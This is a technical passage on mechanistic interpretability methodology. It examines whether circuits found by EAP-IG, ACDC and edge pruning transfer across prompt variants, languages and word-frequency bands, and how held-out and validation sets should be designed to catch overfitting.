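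Translation is a more drastic kind of rewording. Franco and colleagues traced circuits for IOI prompts in four languages and found that the same components took part in each, but the signals passing between them were often specific to a language. Related languages had more similar circuits. Franco and colleagues didn't score one language's circuit on another, but the pattern matches what Nainani and colleagues found in English, where the heads stayed the same and the connections changed.

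A circuit that doesn't transfer can mislead people who want to control a model as well as those who want to explain it. In one case, Wu and colleagues took a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt and patched it on another, which made the model more likely to use singular verbs.

### One circuit for two tasks

A circuit's high faithfulness on a varied dataset may not mean that the model handles all the prompts in the same way. Rai and colleagues tested this inference by mixing prompts from two unrelated tasks.

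They kept the discovery set at 600 prompts, half from each task, and ran EAP-IG once on the whole set. They then scored this circuit, and circuits found on either task alone, on held-out prompts from each task separately. The table shows four of the ten task pairs they ran with EAP-IG. Each cell gives the score on the first task, then the second.

| Tasks | Model | First task's circuit | Second task's circuit | Mixed circuit |
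|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, entity binding | Llama | 0.92, −0.17 | 0.12, 0.60 | 0.92, 0.70 |
| Entity binding, sequence completion | Llama | 0.60, 0.02 | −0.12, 0.74 | 0.79, 0.81 |
| Entity binding, sequence completion | Qwen | 0.80, 0.26 | −0.02, 0.62 | 1.25, 0.50 |
| IOI, sequence completion | GPT-2 small | 0.63, 0.24 | −0.47, 0.60 | 0.63, 0.63 |

The addition circuit is useless for entity binding and the entity-binding circuit is nearly useless for addition, but the mixed circuit scores 0.92 and 0.70 on the two tasks, matching the dedicated addition circuit and scoring higher than the entity-binding one. Across all ten pairs, no mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. The mixture doesn't need to be even. In GPT-2, a discovery set with 30% IOI prompts was enough for the mixed circuit to reach 88% of the faithfulness of a circuit found on IOI alone.

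Rai and colleagues checked whether the mixed circuit was a single mechanism serving both tasks by looking at where its edges came from. The circuit for addition and entity binding was essentially two circuits joined together, with some shared parts. Of its edges, 28% were in both dedicated circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

High faithfulness is therefore poor evidence that a model uses one mechanism for a dataset. Scoring the prompts in separate groups doesn't expose the problem, because the mixed circuit does well on each group. What exposes it is finding a circuit on each group alone and testing it on the other, which requires someone to know how to divide the prompts. (Rai and colleagues propose clustering the prompts automatically for this purpose.)

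The result depends partly on circuit size. Five percent of GPT-2's edges is about 1,600, and 5% of Llama's roughly one million is about 50,000. A circuit with thousands of edges has room for two mechanisms, whereas one as small as ACDC's for the greater-than task might have to leave one out. The transfer counts also come only from circuits with 5% of the edges. Rai and colleagues plotted how faithfulness changes as circuits grow, and at small sizes some variants fell well behind while others kept up, so a different cut-off would probably give a different number of failures.

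The pattern also depends on the method. With plain EAP, it held in seven of nine pairs. One exception was the main example, Llama's mixed circuit for addition and entity binding, which scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so it had in effect kept only addition. However, an independent check supports the main result. Rai and colleagues measured every edge in GPT-2 by direct ablation rather than gradient approximation, and the mixed circuit for IOI and sequence completion scored 0.84 on IOI and 0.46 on sequence completion.

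EAP's circuits are often too unfaithful on their own prompts to compare across variants. Of 59 circuits that Rai and colleagues scored on the variant that produced them, 17 had a faithfulness below 0.3, including four at or below zero. Six of GPT-2's seven IOI circuits were below 0.3, and the worst scored −0.85. If a circuit has low faithfulness on its own prompts, its failure on other prompts isn't evidence of overfitting, and Rai and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from those cases. The main count of 136 pairs uses EAP-IG, whose circuits never scored below 0.3 on their own variant and had a median of 0.90.

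The mixed tasks may not be fully separate. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used EAP-IG to find the most important attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks, including IOI and addition, in five models. Switching off the components for one task reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off the components for a different task. Most of these components were MLP blocks shared by nearly all the tasks.

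This doesn't contradict the mixture experiment, which ablates everything outside a circuit and counts edges instead of whole components. But it means that "two mechanisms" here refers to two sets of connections between mostly the same components. The same caution applies to variants of a single task.

Faithfulness can also mislead researchers choosing between circuits for one task. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four automated methods on tasks with a known reference circuit, 30 times per task with 100 discovery prompts each time. In some comparisons between circuits of equal size from the same method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score behaved worse on held-out prompts.

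## If two prompt sets give different circuits, does the model compute differently?

Rai and colleagues compared circuits by scoring each one on the other's prompts. Counting the edges that two circuits share takes less compute. Researchers who find few shared edges often conclude that the model works differently on the two prompt sets, but the Jaccard overlap of their edges is weak evidence either way.

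Circuits that share most of their edges can still behave very differently. On TripleIO prompts, the published IOI circuit scored far higher than the model, despite an 85% edge overlap with the circuit that Nainani and colleagues found for those prompts. Circuits that share few edges can also perform the same task, and several studies from 2026 suggest this is common.

### How one mechanism can give two circuits

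Suppose a model carries the same information along two routes, A and B, and needs only one. ACDC runs with a threshold of 0.001 and tests A first. On one prompt set, removing A raises the divergence by 0.0009, because B still works, so ACDC discards A and then has to keep B. On another prompt set, removing A raises the divergence by 0.0011, so ACDC keeps A. Removing B then raises the divergence by less than the threshold, so ACDC discards B. The two circuits contain different routes, although the model runs both routes on every prompt.

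Overlap also depends on circuit size. Two random sets that each contain a fraction $p$ of the model's edges have an expected Jaccard overlap of about $p/(2-p)$. That is 1.5% for circuits with 3% of the edges and 18% for circuits with 31%, so the same overlap exceeds chance by more when the circuits are small.

A difference in size also limits how much two circuits can overlap. A 10-edge circuit and a 28-edge circuit can't overlap by more than 10/28, or 0.36. Méloux and colleagues found circuits of these sizes for the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by changing two settings of EAP-IG. Each circuit disagreed with the model on about a fifth of the prompts, and their overlap was 0.086.

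### Resampled and paraphrased prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits vary when the prompts change. They ran EAP-IG on bootstrap samples of one dataset, fresh datasets from the same source, and paraphrased prompts, then averaged the overlap between pairs of circuits within each group. The overall mean overlap was 0.561 for bootstrap samples, 0.790 for fresh datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. This suggests that paraphrasing changes a circuit less than resampling does.

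However, Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts because they are so simple. The paraphrase mean therefore covers five combinations of model and task, while the other two means cover eight. The table shows the five combinations that all three means cover.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
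| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The order stays the same, but paraphrases lead fresh datasets only because of the instruction-tuned model's result on greater-than. Without that row, the means are 0.79 for paraphrases and 0.81 for fresh datasets, which is no real difference.

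The low bootstrap figure is harder to explain. The bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing fresh data, so two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh datasets of the same size. The large gap suggests that the runs differed in some other way, perhaps in the size or content of the starting dataset. The circuits' errors also suggest this. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits from bootstrap samples disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for fresh datasets and 16% for paraphrases.

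The ordering therefore shows only that these paraphrases changed the circuits about as little as new prompts from the same source did, not that wording matters less than sampling noise. Overlap also doesn't measure whether a circuit found on one wording is faithful on another.

Méloux and colleagues write that a circuit may change with the sample because several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, or because of noise that more data would remove. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples exceeds 0.8. None of the five combinations in the table reaches 0.8.

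### Why an overlap needs a ceiling

The overlap between circuits from two wordings means little unless it is compared with the overlap between two circuits from the same wording. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* estimates this same-wording ceiling with a split-half baseline, averaged over ten random splits. It uses random sets of edges as a floor, and their overlap was always below 7%.

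The tasks are to rate how grammatical a sentence is (CoLA), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and how similar two sentences are (STS-B). One paraphrase rewords the instruction, and the other also renames the field labels, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:". The table shows the percentage overlap for circuits of 100 edges.

| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too |
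|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CoLA | 75.6 | 67.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MNLI | 61.7 | 74.0 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, STS-B | 75.2 | 59.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, CoLA | 34.9 | 56.2 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B, MNLI | 64.8 | 53.6 | 43.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B, STS-B | 77.2 | 59.4 | 45.6 |

Gemma's CoLA circuits from before and after rewording overlap by 56%. The ceiling for comparison is the overlap between circuits from two halves of the same data, which is only 35%, so there is no sign that rewording changed anything.

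The individual results are weaker support than the average for the study's conclusion that rewording changes a circuit about as much as resampling does. The original and reworded circuits overlap more than the circuits from the two halves in two rows, and 8 to 18 points less in the other four. If wording had no effect, the original and reworded circuits should overlap more than the halves do, because the reworded prompts ask about the same sentences as the originals, whereas the halves have no prompt pairs in common and each contains fewer than 100. Rewording therefore probably changes which edges the method selects, and renaming the labels clearly does.

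### Frequency bands and interchangeable circuits

Overlap figures alone can't show whether such changes matter for the computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by keeping the task and sentence pattern fixed and varying only how common the words were. In their copying task, the model sees five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and must output the sixth. They divided words into bands by how often they occur in the training text of the Pythia models, a family of language models with public training data. Each of the four main bands contained 703 lowercase words, with word lengths matched across bands.

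They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they drew three datasets from each of the four bands and three from a control condition that sampled words by their natural frequency. This gave 75 circuits (5 models × 5 conditions × 3 datasets).

Most of the variation between circuits came from repeating the extraction. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band had an overlap of only 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The circuits still looked specialised, because circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands in every model, by 0.013 to 0.032, and the difference was statistically reliable.

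On average, the circuits were only slightly specialised to their own bands. In Pythia-1.4B, a circuit gave the right word on 88% of prompts from its own band and 86% from the other conditions. Only 21–27% of the edges in that model appeared in all three circuits extracted from a band, but each circuit did as well on the other datasets from its band as on its own.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then looked for the edges that the circuits shared. The edges present in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model, but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges present in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four models above 70 million parameters, so the edges that appeared in only one band were almost unnecessary.

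They also report that adding a band's own edges (those found in only one condition) to the universal core helped the other bands 81–97% as much as it helped that band. However, the gains match the whole gap between the core and the full circuit in all five models (0.76 in the largest), so the test seems to have added everything outside the core, which would make it another version of the whole-circuit comparison.

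Another test, which didn't use circuits, replaced the model's internal state at the last word of one prompt with its state from another prompt, and checked whether the model then gave the other prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. The swap worked best in a late layer, where the state probably already contains the answer. The result shows that the model stores the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence that the model finds the answer in the same way.

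### Where the averages hide a difference

The 86% average on other bands hides poor transfer in one direction. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The full model scored at least 92.9% on every band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. This is consistent with the model using a single mechanism, from which ACDC removes too many edges when run on common words. Even so, treating the common-word circuit as the model's copying circuit would lead to wrong conclusions about rare words.

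Their shorter version of the task, which leaves out the ten unrelated words, has a similar problem. The scores are for Pythia-160M.

| Circuit found on | Accuracy on short prompts | Accuracy on standard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Standard prompts | 88.9% | 92.4% |

They report a transfer efficiency of 96.7%, the average of 80.4/82.7 and 88.9/92.4. Each ratio divides a circuit's score on the other prompt set by its score on the set where it was found. Rai and colleagues' shortfall instead compares the circuit with the one found on the other set. By that measure, the short-prompt circuit scores 12 points lower than the standard circuit on standard prompts, while the standard circuit scores 6 points higher than the short-prompt circuit on short prompts. So the standard circuit transfers well to short prompts, but the short-prompt circuit transfers noticeably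 worse to standard prompts, even though the wording and the rule are unchanged.

### Edge-level and source-level scores

These comparisons depend on which edges the experimenter allows to carry clean activations. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges do. In source-level evaluation, selecting any of a component's outgoing edges keeps all of them clean. For example, if a head feeds 200 later components and the circuit includes one of those connections, source-level evaluation keeps all 200 clean.

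Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the universal core at both edge level and source level. Its accuracy was 22 points higher at source level in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest, where it scored only about 12% at edge level. Whole circuits had less room to improve because they already scored well at edge level.

The same effect can hide differences between circuits. If two circuits use the same components but connect them differently, source-level evaluation restores the missing connections in both, making them nearly identical during the test. The circuits will then appear to transfer even if their selected edges don't. A transfer test meant to compare edges therefore has to score edges.

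### A control with two known mechanisms

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a task with two rules and trained ten small transformers on it. A single token at the start of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the last word and copy the word after it. Under the other, it must ignore the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorised in training.

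Seven of the ten models learned both rules. The researchers switched off either the attention heads or the MLP blocks in the upper three of the four layers. In six models, switching off the heads damaged copying but not the memorised table, and switching off the MLP blocks did the reverse. They then ran the usual ACDC procedure to find circuits in these six.

Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly between datasets. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. A circuit for one rule scored 57.7% on the other, in a test that compares the two rules' answers. Guessing would score about 50%. Adding one rule's edges to the shared core did not help on the other rule.

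The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct. A pretrained model's mechanisms may share heads and MLP blocks and differ only in the signals between them, as Franco and colleagues found for name order. The control doesn't show that the procedure would detect that kind of difference.

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main experiment on subject-verb agreement and again found that circuits transferred broadly between bands. Only one of the five models did reliably better on the band its circuit came from, by 1.9 points. But the rare-word circuits were no longer systematically larger, and in four of the five models circuits transferred better from common words to rare ones than the reverse. The one-way pattern on the copying task is probably not a general effect of word frequency.

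They acknowledge several limits. They used one family of models, two tasks and mostly one discovery method, and extracted only three circuits per condition because all 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours. ACDC also keeps or removes an edge at all token positions at once, so circuits that use the same edge at different positions can look interchangeable. They also tested only changes in vocabulary, whereas Rai and colleagues changed the form of the sentence, which is more likely to make the model use another mechanism.

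### Different circuits on the same prompts

Circuits can differ even when the prompts are the same. To look for such circuits, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, trained a mask over GPT-2's edges to find a subgraph that does the IOI task with every other edge set to zero. They then trained another mask with a penalty for reusing edges from the first subgraph.

The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject on every prompt. They shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%, compared with about 1.9% for random sets of the same sizes. Chen and colleagues then found 20 such subgraphs, and the part common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a subgraph with only three edges. None of the three was essential, because they could still find good subgraphs after ruling out any one of those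 edges.

They conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid circuits a model supports for the same task. This undermines the idea that a difference in edges implies a difference in computation. If prompts from one dataset allow two nearly separate circuits, researchers should expect to find different circuits on two datasets even if the model processes both in the same way.

The model may not use all these circuits when it runs normally. When Chen and colleagues removed the first subgraph from the full model, accuracy fell to 46.2%. This removed only 96 of the second subgraph's 1,289 edges, so either those 96 edges are crucial or the second subgraph works only when the rest of the model is off. Testing a subgraph with everything else set to zero also gives its components inputs that they never receive in normal use. The experiment shows that many sets of edges can be made to produce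 the right name, but not that the model has many independent mechanisms for doing so.

Accuracy is also a weak test of these subgraphs, because a subgraph that always picks the right name gets a perfect score without reproducing any of the model's rare mistakes. Two subgraphs with perfect scores could behave differently on prompts that repeat both names.

### When the model itself may be inconsistent

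Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats differences between circuits as evidence about the model. Sun calls a model circuit-stable if it applies a consistent procedure across versions of a task. If a model uses a different procedure for each input length, for example, there must be some length for which it has no procedure. Méloux and colleagues instead use "stability" for how much an estimated circuit varies between samples.

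Sun tested this on addition in Gemma-2-2B, with one to eight digits in each number, which gives 64 subtasks. Sun scored every edge by the effect of ablating it, instead of choosing a subset of edges, and compared subtasks by the rank correlation of their scores. Linking pairs of subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five groups. Sums that put the longer number first were in a different group from sums that put it second.

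A model that had learned that order doesn't matter in addition would treat a sum the same way whichever number came first. But Gemma did better when the longer number came first, and swapping the numbers sometimes changed its accuracy by more than 20 points. Sun takes the separate groups and the uneven accuracy together as a sign that the model hasn't learned the general rule.

The accuracy gap is good evidence that the model is inconsistent, because the gap doesn't depend on any circuit method. It is weaker evidence that the model uses separate procedures, since a single procedure can be less reliable on some inputs than on others. Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable sign of separate mechanisms on their copying task, even though the smallest Pythia model scored 30.1% on the rarest band and 67.0% on the most common.

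The number of groups also depends on the correlation threshold. At 0.4, all 64 subtasks form a single group, and most of the splitting happens between 0.58 and 0.79. Interpreting these correlations also requires knowing how strongly two samples from the same subtask correlate. If that correlation were only 0.65, a threshold of 0.6 would be too close to the noise to separate procedures reliably.

### Scoring every circuit on every prompt set

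Cross-evaluation, which Rai and colleagues used on their variants, separates these explanations by testing each circuit on the other's prompts. If the two circuits are interchangeable, each should do about as well as the circuit found on those prompts. If the model uses different mechanisms, each should fail, as the circuits for copying and the memorised table did.

| Edge overlap | Result on the other prompt set | Likely explanation |
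|---|---|---|
| Low | Both circuits do as well as the local one | The method picked different edges for the same job |
| Low | Both do much worse | The model uses different mechanisms |
| Low | One does well, the other badly | One circuit contains what the other lacks, or one is a poor circuit |
| High | One or both do much worse | A few edges matter a great deal |

The test needs edge-level scores, circuits that are faithful on their own prompts, and a comparison with repeated extractions from the same prompts. For some of Rai and colleagues' pairs of prompt variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other's prompts, so the differences between those circuits probably don't reflect different mechanisms.

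A successful transfer doesn't prove that the model uses one mechanism, since a large circuit can contain two, as Rai and colleagues' mixed circuits did. A further check is to switch off one circuit's edges in the full model. If the model uses separate mechanisms, this should hurt performance on one prompt set much more than on the other.

Sun's addition result leaves this point open. Sun scores every edge and removes none, so the circuits can't be tested on another subtask until someone chooses a cut-off. A researcher could keep the highest-scoring edges for sums with the longer number first, and separately for sums with the longer number second. The case that Gemma has two procedures for addition would be much stronger if each circuit failed on the other kind of sum, while circuits found from different sets of the same kind of sum worked on each other's sets.

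## What can a held-out test set show?

Researchers usually make a held-out set by generating more prompts than they need and setting some aside at random. If the circuit is about as faithful on these prompts as on the discovery set, they conclude that it hasn't overfitted. But if all the prompts come from one template, both sets share it, so any effect of the template's wording shifts both scores equally. A held-out set can only reveal overfitting to features that differ between it and the discovery set.

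### Ways to hold prompts out

The table lists six possible differences, roughly in order of how far they depart from the discovery set.

| What is new | Overfitting it can catch | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Samples only | Edges selected by chance because there were few prompts | The circuit matches the model on this generator's prompts |
| Names and objects | Edges that respond to particular words | The match extends to similar words in the same sentences |
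| Templates | Edges tied to one sentence's wording, length or layout | The match extends to similar sentences |
| Name order or voice | Reliance on where a name appears | The circuit finds the right name wherever it appears |
| Task variant | A mechanism that covers only one form of the task | The circuit follows the rule in more than one form |
| Counterfactuals | Missing parts whose work the replacement activations did | The circuit needs less help from the rest of the model |

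Random splits rarely hold out names. If a discovery set has 200 IOI prompts, each with two of Wang and colleagues' 100 names, then on average each name appears in four prompts and fewer than two names are missing. To test new names, a researcher has to divide the list of names before generating any prompts. The same applies to objects, which matter because the published circuit did especially badly on prompts about kisses and necklaces.

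New counterfactuals differ from the other changes because the clean prompts can stay the same. A researcher might replace only the repeated name during discovery, then replace the name, the place and the object for the test. Researchers can combine held-out counterfactuals with any other row of the table.

The further the held-out set is from the discovery set, the more a pass shows and the harder a failure is to interpret. A drop in faithfulness on new samples of the same templates comes from noise. A drop on a new task variant might mean that the circuit overfitted, that the model uses another mechanism there, or that no circuit of that size does well on the variant. Finding a circuit on the variant, as Rai and colleagues did, helps rule out the last explanation.

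Held-out prompts aren't always harder than discovery prompts. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looked for the circuit behind GPT-2 small's answer to a single IOI prompt. Running EAP-IG on the prompt itself didn't produce a faithful circuit, but running it on randomly chosen paraphrases produced small, faithful ones. Wu and Barez attribute this to noisy gradients and to edge scores that ignore how edges work together. Equal scores on discovery and held-out prompts can therefore mean that a circuit is poor on both, so a researcher should also check that the scores are good.

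### Leaving out one template at a time

The IOI task has 15 templates in two name orders, which makes 30 combinations. In a leave-one-template-out test, each template takes a turn as the held-out set. For GPT-2 small, the test could work like this:

1. **Fix the claim and the procedure.** The claim might be that the circuit picks the indirect object in active English sentences about two people. The researcher also fixes the discovery method, metric, ablation and candidate sizes, say 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 edges.
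2. **Divide the names.** Of the 100 names, 60 go to discovery, 20 to validation and 20 to the final test.
3. **Set one template aside in both orders.** Its ABBA and BABA versions differ only in the order of the first two names, so leaving one of them in the discovery set would give away the wording.
4. **Choose the size.** The researcher runs discovery on 11 of the other 14 templates, scores each candidate size on the remaining three, and keeps the best.
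5. **Find the circuit.** They rerun discovery on all 14 templates at that size.
6. **Score it.** They test the circuit on new prompts from the 14 templates and on prompts from the one they set aside, separately for each order. Both tests use the 20 test names, so new names can't explain a gap between them.
7. **Find a circuit for comparison.** They run discovery on the held-out template alone, at the same size, and score the result on the same test prompts.
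8. **Repeat** for the other 14 templates.

This takes three discovery runs per template, or 45 in total. Bhaskar and colleagues timed three methods on 200 IOI prompts with one GPU. EAP took 21 seconds, edge pruning 2,756 seconds and ACDC 18,783 seconds, so 45 runs would take about 16 minutes with EAP, 34 hours with edge pruning and 10 days with ACDC. Edge pruning and ACDC could take longer, because they may need a separate run for each candidate size.

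The final table would have 30 rows. These six use invented scores to show how to read it:

| Template left out | Order | Score on the other 14 | Score on the one left out | Score of its own circuit | Extra unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABBA | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| 1 | BABA | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| 2 | ABBA | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| 2 | BABA | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
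| 3 | ABBA | 0.88 | 1.25 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| 3 | BABA | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.95 | −0.03 |

The last column shows how much farther the transferred circuit's score is from 1 than the score of the template's own circuit. Using distances matters for template 3 in ABBA order, where the circuit scores 1.25, because a comparison that penalised only low scores would count this as a success.

In this example, the circuit transfers to template 1 but fails on templates 2 and 3 in ABBA order. Scores on the other 14 templates stay between 0.87 and 0.92, so an ordinary random split would not have revealed these failures.

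A summary of the full table should give the typical and worst rows for each order, and count the rows where the extra unfaithfulness exceeds the noise floor. The sample size for a claim about templates is 15, however many prompts each template generates. If all 15 pass, and they are a random sample of the sentences the claim covers, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence, since 0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). In practice the uncertainty is greater, because any two discovery sets share 13 of their 14 templates.

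The test also produces 15 different circuits, and the one a researcher would publish is a sixteenth circuit, found on all the templates. The results in the table therefore apply to the discovery procedure rather than the published circuit. If the 15 circuits share few edges, the researcher should report that too.

Leaving out one template isn't a severe test for IOI because the templates are so similar. Thirteen describe giving, so at least 12 of those remain in the discovery set. Holding out the two templates about saying something, or the six that open with "Then", would be a stronger test.

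### The splits researchers use

Most published splits are random. Bhaskar and colleagues drew their 200 IOI training prompts at random from a dataset with 30 templates. If the templates are equally common, there is only about a 3% chance that the training prompts leave out at least one template, so the 36,084 test prompts almost certainly all use templates that also appear in training. Their greater-than dataset has only five templates, with 150 training prompts and 12,240 test prompts.

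A test set drawn from the same templates as the training set can catch overfitting to sampling noise, but such noise doesn't seem to be the main problem for edge pruning on IOI. When Bhaskar and colleagues increased the training set from 200 prompts to 100,000, the circuit's KL divergence from the model fell only from 0.25 to 0.20. The remaining error has some other source, such as the limit on the number of edges. The test doesn't show how much larger the divergence would be on a template missing from training.

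They also studied how CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, evaluates expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They found one circuit on prompts with an instruction and another on few-shot prompts, which replace the instruction with three solved examples, and then tested each circuit on both formats.

| | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
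|---|---|---|
| Full model | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit (1,041 edges) | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Few-shot circuit (1,464 edges) | 75.75% | 87.25% |

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model relies largely on shared mechanisms in the two formats, but that each format needs some additional components. The few-shot circuit is only 3.5 points worse than the instruction circuit on instruction prompts, but the instruction circuit is 12.75 points worse than the few-shot circuit on few-shot prompts. That gap is large, since guessing would score about 50%, and a random split within either format would not have shown it.

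Zhang and colleagues kept their IOI discovery, validation and test prompts separate, including the counterfactuals. But all of the prompts come from the same 15 templates in the same two orders, so even their test set of 100,000 prompts measures only how well a circuit generalizes to new samples from those templates.

For larger models, circuits were found on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's public training set and scored on its public test set. On the ARC tasks, the test questions differ from the training questions in wording and subject, which makes this a harder test than scoring on new IOI samples. But all the ARC questions are multiple-choice science questions that the model answers with an option letter, and every counterfactual changes the option symbols. A pass therefore supports a claim only about science questions in this format. The label "public" suggests the benchmark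 also has a private test set. A private set would stop developers from tuning their methods on the test prompts, but if its prompts had the same format, it wouldn't test whether circuits depend on the format.

### A transfer score in a software library

In July 2026, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced CircuitKIT, a library for finding and testing circuits. One of its tests measures generalisation by scoring a circuit on a related task without rediscovering it:

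$$T(C) = \frac{F_{\text{target}}(C)}{F_{\text{source}}(C)}$$

Here $F$ is normalised faithfulness. For IOI, the related task is "double_io", which uses two-sentence contexts. A score of 1 means the circuit is as faithful on the related task as on the source task. The library marks the result invalid when the source score is too close to zero.

By default, though, CircuitKIT computes the ratio from the circuit's raw scores (such as its logit differences) instead of the normalised ones, which leaves the full model's performance out of the comparison. Nainani and colleagues measured a logit difference of 3.174 for the published IOI circuit on their TripleIO prompts, compared with 3.119 on ordinary prompts. The raw ratio is 1.02, which looks like perfect transfer, but the model's own logit difference had fallen by about 65%. If the counterfactual baseline is zero, the circuit's normalised score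 is 2.586 on TripleIO and 0.895 on ordinary prompts. The ratio of these scores is 2.89, which shows that the circuit no longer matches the model.

Even the normalised ratio only compares the circuit with itself on the source task, so a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.4 on both tasks gets a perfect score of 1. Rai and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the circuit with one found on the target task. Seth and colleagues don't report a generalisation score in any of their seven experiments, so the test's usefulness is still unproven.

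They did run another of the library's tests, which measures how much a circuit's score changes when the prompts change. On a task about refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, paraphrasing did not change the circuit's score, and swapping who does what to whom lowered it by 5%. However, the library rejected changes that altered a prompt's length, so the test included only the rewordings most similar to the originals. The circuit also contained 256 of the model's 364 components, and a circuit that large is likely to pass many tests because most of the model is still running.

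### Choosing the circuit's size on the test set

In most discovery methods, researchers must choose a threshold or a number of edges. If they try several and report the one that scores best on the test set, the test set has become part of the discovery process, and the score will tend to be too high.

Suppose ten circuits of different sizes all have a true faithfulness of 0.80, and each test score has random error with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 0.86 on average, but only about 0.80 on fresh prompts. The gap is smaller in practice, because circuits of different sizes share edges and researchers score them on the same prompts, so their errors tend to go in the same direction.

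A separate validation set solves this problem. Researchers choose the circuit size on the validation prompts and use the test prompts once, at the end. For EAP-IG and edge pruning, Zhang and colleagues took the smallest circuit with a validation faithfulness of at least 0.85 under resample ablation. On the IOI test set, the EAP-IG circuit scored 0.905 and the edge pruning circuit scored 1.002 under the same ablation. The test set revealed a shortfall on the docstring task, where the EAP-IG circuit chosen this way scored 0.842, slightly below the 0.85 minimum.

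A validation set protects only against the kinds of variation it includes. The edge pruning circuits that scored 1.002 under resample ablation scored 1.486 under mean ablation, which the researchers hadn't used to choose them. Similarly, if the validation prompts come from the discovery templates, the smallest circuit that passes may lack edges that other templates need. Step 4 of the leave-one-template-out design therefore uses separate templates to choose the circuit size.

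Leaks can also happen before anyone compares scores. Researchers may drop a template after seeing that the circuit fails on it, or try several counterfactuals and keep the one that gives the cleanest result. Wu and Barez's finding about paraphrases suggests another kind of leak. If someone finds circuits on 20 paraphrases and reports the circuit that best explains the original prompt, that prompt is no longer held out.

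### When the better-scoring circuit does worse

Keeping the validation and test sets separate helps only if the circuit with the higher validation score tends to be the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) tests this assumption on four tasks in pretrained models (IOI, greater-than, docstring, and predicting the letters of an acronym) and on ten small, partly synthetic models whose circuits are known.

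The researchers ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (which, like edge pruning, learns a mask over edges) 30 times on each task. Each run used 100 discovery prompts and returned a circuit the same size as the reference circuit. They scored the circuits by KL divergence on 100 validation prompts, and by how often the circuit gave the model's answer on 100 different test prompts. For greater-than, the test score was instead how often the circuit gave a valid year.

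The table shows the share of *misranked* pairs for the four pretrained-model tasks. Each pair consists of two circuits from the same method and task, and it is misranked if the circuit with the better validation score does worse on the test. The number in brackets is how many percentage points worse that circuit was on average. The ablation varied for the validation score, but the test always used resample ablation.

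| Method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

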